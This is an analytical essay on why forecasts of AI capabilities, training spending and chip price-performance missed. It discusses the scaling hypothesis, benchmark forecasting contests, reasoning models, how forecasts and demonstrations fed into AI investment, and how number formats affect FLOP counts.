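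Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's specific capabilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for one day than for a season. Arithmetic can also produce sudden jumps in scores. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the score from 0.1 percent to 35 percent. A model can therefore improve a lot while its score stays near zero, and a forecaster who extrapolates from that score will expect very little improvement.

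### The scaling hypothesis and its opponents

Gwern set out the case for much larger models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behavior, because such behavior is the easiest way to do well on everything they have to predict.

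The argument for the scaling hypothesis starts from what a model must learn to predict text. It first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then which topics go together. Its remaining errors are in passages where a good prediction depends on knowing something, such as that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, or on following an argument. To predict as well as people do, a model would have to learn these things too. Gwern had long found this logical but unconvincing, since the training might take more text than exists, or the model might never get past surface patterns. Gwern found GPT-3 persuasive because it was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and its loss was still falling in line with the earlier trend, when Gwern had expected the gains to be shrinking by then.

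Training with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but Gwern acknowledged knowing of nobody who could say what a model with that loss would be able to do.

Gwern attributed the rival view to DeepMind and called it the "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each part of a brain-like system. They could scale up each part once it existed, but compute was mainly a tool for finding the algorithms. Others doubted that language models in particular would lead much further. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that future models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning.

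The two sides therefore expected different levels of spending. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million, and according to Gwern, many researchers thought scaling it up a hundredfold was absurd. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were affordable at $10 million to $100 million, a range that includes the later estimates of GPT-4's cost. But even Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. By 2022, Gwern was complaining in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people dismissed the gains from scale as "boringly obvious".

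### The 2021 forecasting contest

The clearest early misses were in forecasts of test scores. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions. The best model solved 6.9 percent, while a computer science PhD student who didn't like mathematics solved about 40 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the accuracy of their GPT-2 models rose from 5.4 to 6.9 percent as model size increased from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take about 10³⁵ parameters, so they concluded the field would need new algorithms.

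In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor and co-creator of the MATH benchmark, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score AI would reach on each of four tests by 30 June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Outcome | Inside the 90 percent range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no, above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no, above |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
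| Image recognition under attack (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra contributes to, notes that the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The prizes were small, and the platform limited how wide some ranges could be. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that used a tool without this limit, gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent even by 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contestants did.

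### How much of the surprise came from scale

The 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They further trained PaLM, Google's largest language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They then had it write up to 64 solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer. They did the same with two smaller versions, but with up to 256 solutions per problem.

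| Parameters | PaLM | With technical training | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The extra training let even the smallest PaLM, about a twentieth of GPT-3's size, beat the forecast. Even the largest would have scored below it without that training, so Hendrycks and colleagues were largely right that scale alone wouldn't be enough. At PaLM's rate of improvement, reaching 40 percent would still have taken almost eight more orders of magnitude in size. But the new methods were quite simple, arrived within about 15 months, and worked much better on large models than on small ones.

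The comparison also depended on luck. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. The best published score until then was 6.9 percent, so the forecasts would have been too high if they had come due a day earlier. But luck can't explain the next year's error. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the forecasters had expected about 21 percent by June 2023, and the outcome was 69.6 percent. For June 2025 they predicted 52 percent, with a range of roughly 40 to 60. The best score had reached 94.8 percent before 2025 began, according to the forecasting question Barnett (2021) posted, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

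Scale also explained only part of the improvement on MMLU. Chinchilla had the winning score, 67.5 percent, while GPT-3 had scored 44 percent using more than half as much compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from using compute better, which counts as algorithmic progress in a compute forecast.

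A forecaster who accepted the scaling hypothesis in 2021 wouldn't necessarily have predicted 50 percent on MATH. But the hypothesis was a reason to give a much wider range, because it implied that large models could gain abilities their current scores didn't show. GPT-3's sudden success at addition was already a public example. Steinhardt's forecasts from July 2022, made after he saw the first results, did much better. The 2023 outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU.

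### The XPT's benchmark forecasts

The XPT closed four months after Minerva, so its participants could have learned from the same surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability that participants had given to the progress that occurred.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
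| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four measures, although they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. These measures all test language or mathematics, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

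The superforecasters' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the outcome was 0.01 million, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. More likely, they treated AI test scores as quantities that change slowly. That assumption works well for much of what superforecasters predict, including many of the other XPT questions.

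Forecasters have sometimes expected too much of AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence that people had overestimated progress. In Steinhardt's contest, the image recognition score was also below the forecast. The evidence that forecasters consistently underestimated progress is limited to large language models from about 2021 onward.

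### Which forecasts this explains

Neither Bio Anchors nor Davidson's model allows for networks ceasing to improve as they get larger, and Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right. Someone fully confident in scaling could still have made her error in estimating algorithmic progress.

Doubts about scaling matter for judgmental forecasts, in which people estimate a quantity without an explicit model. They lower the test scores a forecaster expects, and also the spending that seems plausible. To see how much, suppose that a training run costing S is worth this much to its developer:

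V(S) = V₀ · (S ÷ S₀)^r

V₀ is the value of a run that costs S₀, and r, which is below 1, determines how quickly value rises with spending. The developer should keep adding to the budget until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. Setting the derivative of V equal to 1 gives the best budget:

S = S₀ · (r · V₀ ÷ S₀)^(1 ÷ (1 − r))

With invented numbers, let a $10 million run be worth $20 million.

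| r | Gain in value from doubling the spending | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | $10 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | $105 million |
| 0.9 | 87% | $3.6 billion |

Two forecasters who agree on the value of today's models can still predict training budgets that differ by a factor of hundreds if they expect different gains from more compute. A forecaster who expects modest gains will see $10 million as a normal budget for a training run and expect any larger spending to be temporary. One XPT team reasoned similarly when it suspected that researchers had been spending to show off.

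The two groups' answers fit this explanation. Planned Obsolescence reports that the groups expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. The superforecasters, who thought fast progress on the tests less likely, were at the low end of that range. But two groups are too few to establish a link, and the participants' outdated figure for current spending would have lowered their forecasts whatever they believed about scaling.

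Scaling laws may also have encouraged spending by reducing its risk. Ganguli and colleagues argue that they "de-risk" investment, since a developer can calculate in advance how much a larger run will lower the loss. A company that knows roughly what result to expect can justify a larger budget than it would give an ordinary experiment.

### Reasoning models

From 2024, developers also got more capability from a given amount of training compute by applying reinforcement learning to trained language models. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they also use more compute at run time. Majority voting, an early and cruder way to raise accuracy at run time, had added 17 points to Minerva's score on MATH with no further training.

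Epoch AI, in an article written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy blog, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's original training. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, using another 10 percent of compute on ordinary training would have lowered the loss by about half a percent.

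The Chinese developer DeepSeek had similar results. Its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the original training.

Scott Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024 but doubts that this contributed much to the miss in Bio Anchors. He argues that Cotra wasn't measuring the quantity that changed, and that the effect was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

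METR's time horizons, published in January 2026, suggest that the effect was larger than this. In the fit to models released since 2019, the horizon grew 3.6-fold a year, while effective compute grew 10.7-fold by Alexander's figures. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore corresponded to a horizon about 3.5 times longer. In the fit to models released since 2024, the horizon grew 17-fold a year. If the same relationship holds, the faster growth was equivalent to about 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, or 2.5 over two years. The fit to models released since 2023, in which the horizon grew more slowly, gives about one extra order of magnitude over two years.

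A gain of 1 to 2.5 orders of magnitude is a noticeable part of twelve. It brings the date of transformative AI forward by about 1 to 2.5 years at Epoch AI's growth rates, and by three to seven years at Cotra's slower ones. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because it attributes all of the acceleration to reasoning models and because, as Fithian found, progress is easier on part of METR's scale than on the rest.

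Alexander is still probably right about the main cause of the miss. Epoch AI's earlier study of language models, which ended in 2023, found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that covers more than three-quarters of the gap between Cotra's 1.3-fold rate and the threefold rate in Alexander's table, so Bio Anchors would have been far too slow even without reasoning models. Those models matter more for forecasts that started from 2023 or 2024 and assumed that the old relationship between training compute and capability would continue.

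Whether reasoning models brought a single jump or lasting faster growth also matters for those forecasts. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for ordinary training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started with a tenth of the compute used for ordinary training, it would catch up after one more tenfold increase. After that, it could grow little faster than total training compute, which is a reason to expect the extra growth to fade.

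Cotra made new predictions for 2026 in mid-January, more than a year after reasoning models became available, so any extrapolation of recent progress would have included them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. Later that year she decided that AI had also disproved her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although on a closer look she found that case more ambiguous.

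## Forecasts and demonstrations that raised the spending they predicted

Some believers in scaling ran or financed AI companies, so they could act on their forecasts. Spending may have exceeded the published forecasts partly because other forecasts persuaded people to spend. Emails between OpenAI's founders show something like this happening in 2017. The evidence that forecasts contributed to the boom after ChatGPT is weaker, and published ones such as Cotra's probably had little effect on it.

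### Predictions that change their own outcome

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. The best-known kind is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term that comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a solvent bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Merton pointed out that people react to predictions about themselves, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior in a way that makes the prediction fail.

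Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a belief caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. A teacher who expects a student to do well may cause the good results or may just have noticed real talent, and the two cases look alike from outside. Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand what is happening, as depositors do in a bank run. By that stricter definition, AI spending mostly doesn't qualify as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because developers knew that large models would exist only if somebody paid for them.

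A published forecast can be right even if publishing it changes the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was impossible for economic forecasts, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, argued that it was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a simple version of the proof. If the forecast and the outcome are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(f) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes f, then R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. So if R has no jumps, there must be some value f at which R(f) = f, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

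The proof doesn't help anyone find that value. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if R has jumps, but this takes many rounds of publishing and observing. A forecaster of AI spending gets only one new total a year. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

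Perdomo connects this problem to the critique that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that relationships in past data depend on what people expected at the time, so a model fitted to that data can fail once a new policy changes their expectations. A growth rate fitted to years when few investors believed in scaling can fail in the same way once more of them are convinced.

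### A feedback equation for spending

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictive model "performatively stable" if it is still the best choice on the data that results from using it.

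For AI spending, a simple version is

g = g₀ + b·f

where f is the forecast growth rate, g is the actual one, and g₀ is what growth would be if nobody acted on forecasts. The strength of the feedback, b, is how many percentage points of growth each point of forecast growth adds. The forecast is right when f equals g, which gives

g = g₀ ÷ (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues get the same form for a biased coin whose odds move toward the prediction.

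Epoch AI's first range for growth in training spending was centered on 62.7 percent a year, with a middle 80 percent of 34 to 91 percent. It can serve as the range of a forecaster who assumed that forecasts and demonstrations would not raise spending.

| b | Yearly growth in spending | Increase over five years | Inside the 80 percent range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 11-fold | yes |
| 0.2 | 78% | 18-fold | yes |
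| 0.3 | 90% | 24-fold | yes, barely |
| 0.4 | 105% | 36-fold | no |
| 0.5 | 125% | 58-fold | no |

Growth eventually leaves the range if b is above about 0.31, though this may take more than one round of forecasting. If b is 0.4 and a forecaster first publishes 62.7 percent, growth is 88 percent, which is still inside the range. If the forecaster then raises the forecast to 88 percent and funders respond again, growth reaches 98 percent, and further rounds bring it close to 105 percent.

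This explains the misses only if b rose after the records ended. If funders had already been responding to forecasts just as strongly, the historical growth rate would include the feedback, and extrapolating it would give the right answer. The size of a miss is also not enough to determine b. A b of about 0.7 would account for the move from the center of Epoch AI's first range to the center of its second, 196 percent, but that change came from choosing different training runs.

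### Forecasts in OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI's founders planned in 2015 to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, a co-founder, thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The nonprofit fell far short of that amount, raising less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

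The estimates that followed had more effect. According to OpenAI, its founders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a nonprofit to raise. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces an email of 12 July 2017 in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made this case to Musk. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, and thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. Greg Brockman, another founder, met Musk the next day and noted that, on the chips, Musk "said do what we need to do".

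This is about as direct as such evidence gets, since the forecast, the request and the approval all fall within two days. It still doesn't fully pass Biggs's test, because Musk might have agreed without the forecast. A month earlier, he had replied to a request for more chips by saying that compute should not be a constraint. The forecast didn't have to be accurate to be useful. Sutskever also expected AI to have solved robotics completely and to be winning programming competitions consistently within three years, and by 2020 it had done neither.

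A large forecast can also put a funder off. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on who would control a for-profit company. That December he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He did not provide the money, although he had accepted their estimate of the cost. Similar numbers led OpenAI's remaining leaders to seek more funding. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that the company needed investors because it estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July. By October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019), chief executive Sam Altman was saying publicly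 that this was nowhere near enough.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, and it had a reason to present its for-profit arm as necessary. The emails are still much better evidence than its later recollections, because the founders wrote them before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out.

The best document on why Microsoft first invested in OpenAI is a June 2019 email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, which became public in the US antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. The first investment came before both GPT-3 and OpenAI's first scaling-law paper, so neither can have caused it.

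Scaling did become part of later pitches. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on a fundraising document in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch combined forecasts about compute and competition, and investors could have responded to either.

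The most famous public forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It extrapolated from the growth of training compute to forecast AGI by about 2027 and a trillion-dollar cluster of chips by about 2030. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. The forecast clearly attracted money, since the fund's investors were backing his view of AI. But a fund that buys shares on the stock market mostly pays their previous owners, so it adds to data center construction only indirectly. The essay also came too late to have started the boom, because AI chip sales had already surged in 2023.

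### Demonstrations

Working systems may have persuaded more people than forecasts did. In an early example, an OpenAI program beat some of the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches on 11 August 2017. In the same set of emails, Musk told the other founders that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". That step was to set up a for-profit company, which they had already been discussing in July. The negotiations then broke down, and OpenAI says that Musk withheld his funding during them. So the demonstration sped up a decision but didn't bring in more of his money.

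The sequence of demonstration followed by investment is more striking for later systems. Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021, the year after GPT-3. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, it announced a third and much larger investment, which the press reported as about $10 billion. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, two weeks later. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and by 2025 it had carried out the most expensive training run then known.

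The timing alone is misleading in at least one of these cases. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. ChatGPT may still have made the investment larger or quicker. Since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, Microsoft may have been reacting to a demonstration that the public hadn't seen.

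Musk's case is different because he had put his earlier view in writing. The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from his lawsuit, lists a December 2018 email in which he gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant and said that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He already believed by then that the work would cost billions a year, so he can't have learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that scale was expensive. He did learn from them that a company other than Google could succeed, which may be why he was now willing to pay for one. This is an inference from the order of events, and he could also have had personal reasons for wanting to compete with OpenAI.

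### Would the money have come anyway?

Revenue and rivalry could have raised spending even without forecasts. Revenue explains the early investments poorly, since OpenAI had hardly any in 2019. It explains the boom much better, though by mid-2025 the large cloud companies' capex had grown faster than their revenue.

Rivalry with Google was present from the beginning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, begins with a May 2015 email from Altman to Musk. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Sutskever's 2017 request for chips included an estimate that Google's AI research group had around 100,000 of them.

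Rivalry depends partly on forecasts. A company has no reason to match a competitor's chip purchases unless it thinks the chips will produce something valuable. Merton gives the example of two countries that believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's arms purchases until they make war likely. Each country is reacting to its rival, but it finds the rival's purchases alarming because it expects war. In the same way, rivalry can make a belief in scaling lead to much more spending than it would if a company had no rivals.

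The feedback equation gives a rough test of whether published forecasts drove the capex boom. At the start of 2025, analysts expected growth of roughly 20 percent. If growth without any feedback would have been 28 percent, the average from 2020 to 2022, then reaching the actual 73 percent would take a b of 2.25, so each point of forecast growth would have added more than two points to spending growth. That is hard to believe, especially when the forecast was below the old trend. If expectations drove the boom, they were the companies' own, which were much higher than any the analysts published.

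The published AI forecasts are also unlikely to have raised the spending they predicted. OpenAI's founders wrote their emails in 2017 and 2018, before Cotra, Davidson or Epoch AI had published any of the forecasts discussed here. The XPT's forecasts of training costs were too low to have encouraged more spending. Most of the forecasts that did raise spending came from people who were seeking funding.

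Reflexivity therefore explains some misses much better than others. People funded OpenAI's early growth, and so GPT-4, because they believed in scaling, and GPT-4 made the XPT's estimates of training costs too low. Demonstrations probably explain part of the capex boom, though the documents don't include an estimate of how much. They did not visibly speed up growth in the cost of the largest training run. Cotra's error on algorithmic progress came mainly from the record she used, although more money does pay for more researchers and experiments.

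### Forecasts that reduce spending

Feedback can also be negative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, sends drivers there, and so makes the prediction false. A forecast that AI will soon be dangerous could lead developers or governments to slow AI development, and the danger would then arrive later than predicted.

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which suggests that Anthropic was acting on risks it expected.

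A six-week delay has little effect on the inputs. If the cost of frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year, the delay lowers spending at any given date by about a tenth and leaves the growth rate unchanged. It may not affect the largest run in the world at all, because other developers can continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

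Negative feedback would also have to be much stronger than positive feedback to cause a miss, because g₀ ÷ (1 − b) rises ever more steeply as b approaches 1 and flattens out as b becomes more negative. In the example based on Epoch AI's range, growth rises above the top when b reaches 0.31 but falls below the bottom only when b reaches −0.84.

Warnings don't reliably slow anyone down, and for some of OpenAI's founders a forecast of danger was a reason to compete. In a 2015 email, Altman treated dangerous AI as something that was coming regardless and proposed another AI project in response. Sutskever later wrote to Musk that OpenAI shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

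### How models treat investment

A forecaster who extrapolates spending leaves out this feedback. Davidson's model represents a demonstration in a simple way, by having investment grow faster once enough important actors "wake up" to the economic and strategic potential of AI. But he set the new growth rate himself, and he acknowledged as a significant weakness that he had not modeled firms' incentives to invest in AI research and large training runs. He noted that progress could therefore be slower than he predicted if AI companies capture so little of the value they create that they can't raise money for runs costing much more than about $5 billion.

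Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, derives investment from its expected payoff. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who controls the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and investment in AI chips, research and other capital. More investment means more effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises future output. The planner chooses the path with the greatest total benefit from consumption, with later benefits counting for less. Building quickly costs extra, so the planner spreads investment over time.

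In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation will take. The forecast the planner acts on is therefore always correct, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, and the planner invests long before AI earns anything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain why the amounts are so large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value, so it is worth paying a great deal to get it sooner. The model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, which is about 60 times the hyperscalers' actual total capex.

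Two optional settings lower the figure. One makes research look less rewarding to the planner, because a real company gets only part of the benefit of its discoveries. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave even odds that it would stop at 30 percent of tasks or could reach all of them. Together the two settings cut AI investment in 2025 to about 15 percent of world output, still almost 40 times hyperscaler capex. They suggest further reasons for the gap, including expected regulation, the cost of robots and errors in the model, but say they can't identify the main one.

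GATE comes closest to modeling the effect of ChatGPT in its uncertainty setting. The planner watches how many tasks AI can do at each level of compute and discards any theory that the result contradicts. Once AI passes 30 percent of tasks in Potlogea and Ho's example, the probability of full automation rises from 50 to 100 percent, and the planner works out a new investment path. A demonstration therefore raises spending, but a persuasive essay or pitch has no effect because the model doesn't include people influencing one another. The technical paper acknowledges that a single planner can't represent competition between AI companies, so the model leaves out the rivalry that appears throughout the founders' emails.

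Using GATE would have raised the top of forecasters' ranges enormously without lowering the bottom. The model came out in March 2025, too late for the forecasts made in 2020 and 2022 but in time for estimates of 2026 capex. At the start of 2025, the analysts' consensus implied about $314 billion for 2026, and the outcome was $777 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outcome lay about a fifth of the way from the consensus to GATE's $25 trillion. A forecaster who had given the model that much weight would have been almost exactly right, but GATE provides no basis for choosing a fifth over a half, which would have given $2.8 trillion. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, advises against treating the results as precise predictions, but a forecaster could still have used them as a reason to put the top of the range well above the extrapolated trend.

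## What a FLOP measures as number formats shrink

Forecasters measure price-performance in FLOP per dollar, but a FLOP can be a multiplication of two 32-bit numbers or of two 4-bit numbers. A chip can do many more 4-bit multiplications per second. Between 2017 and 2026, Nvidia's chips improved 8-fold or 400-fold, depending on which operations one counts. The choice of number format can therefore determine whether a forecast of FLOP per dollar looks too low or too high.

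### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction:

value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

A format's exponent bits determine its range, and its fraction bits determine its accuracy. The last column of the table shows the largest error from rounding a number well within the range.

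| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

Apart from the sign, the 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make the format usable, chips store numbers in small blocks that share a scale factor. In NVFP4, the format used in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each block has 16 numbers and an 8-bit scale factor, so a number takes up 4.5 bits on average. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005, which turns 0.03 into 6. A value of 0.0135 becomes 2.7, which rounds to 3 and later decodes as 0.015. A value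 of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

Chips process shorter numbers faster for two reasons. Multiplying two fractions combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the circuit's size is roughly proportional to the square of the fraction's length. The chip's memory and wiring can also carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time. Speed increases less than circuit size shrinks, partly because the chip still adds up the results at higher precision. On most recent Nvidia chips, halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations per second.

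The earlier move from 32 to 16 bits brought a larger speedup because it came with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates from limited data that 16-bit operations on tensor cores run about ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit ones.

### Structured sparsity

Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia has also advertised speeds "with sparsity". These apply to networks in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. It finishes in half the time, but the advertised speed still includes the skipped operations. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity and 624 trillion with it.

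Developers rarely train large models with sparsity, since ordinary training doesn't produce weights in that pattern. The relevant figure for a training forecast is the "dense" one, without sparsity, but it can be hard to find. Nvidia's H100 page marks its tensor-core speeds with an unexplained asterisk. According to the missing footnote, which appears in an earlier H100 data sheet from Nvidia (2024), speeds are half as high without sparsity.

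Nvidia's *HGX Platform* page mixes dense and sparse figures. It lists 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for a server with eight B200 chips and 32 quadrillion for one with eight Rubin chips, the newest generation. Rubin is 78 percent faster when dense figures are used for both, but its listed figure is lower because it is dense and the B200's is sparse. The page also lists up to ten times the B200's output when running models, but according to a note, this compares Rubin with sparsity to the B200 without it.

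### Five Nvidia chips

The next table gives each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. The V100 figures come from Nvidia's 2019 data sheet, the A100 figures from its A100 data sheet, and the others from the pages above. All are dense speeds except the headline figure, which is the highest floating-point speed Nvidia advertises.

| Chip | Launch | 32-bit | 16-bit | Fastest format for training | Headline |
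|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 624 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3,958 |
| B200 | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 18,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 50,000 |

The V100's larger-memory version followed in 2018. Rubin's figures are still preliminary, although Nvidia already lists systems built on it as available.

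Price-performance growth is growth in speed divided by growth in price. Nvidia's data sheets don't include prices, so the last column below assumes that a Rubin chip costs four times as much as a V100 did.

| What is counted | Growth, V100 to Rubin | Yearly multiple, speed | Yearly multiple, price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 8.3-fold | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 16-bit operations | 32-fold | 1.47 | 1.26 |
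| Fastest format for training | 280-fold | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Headline | 400-fold | 1.95 | 1.67 |

The price assumption affects every row equally, because a chip's price doesn't depend on the number format it uses. Switching from 16-bit operations to the fastest format therefore multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.27 at any price. That is almost as large as the entire yearly growth factor of 1.32 that Cotra expected.

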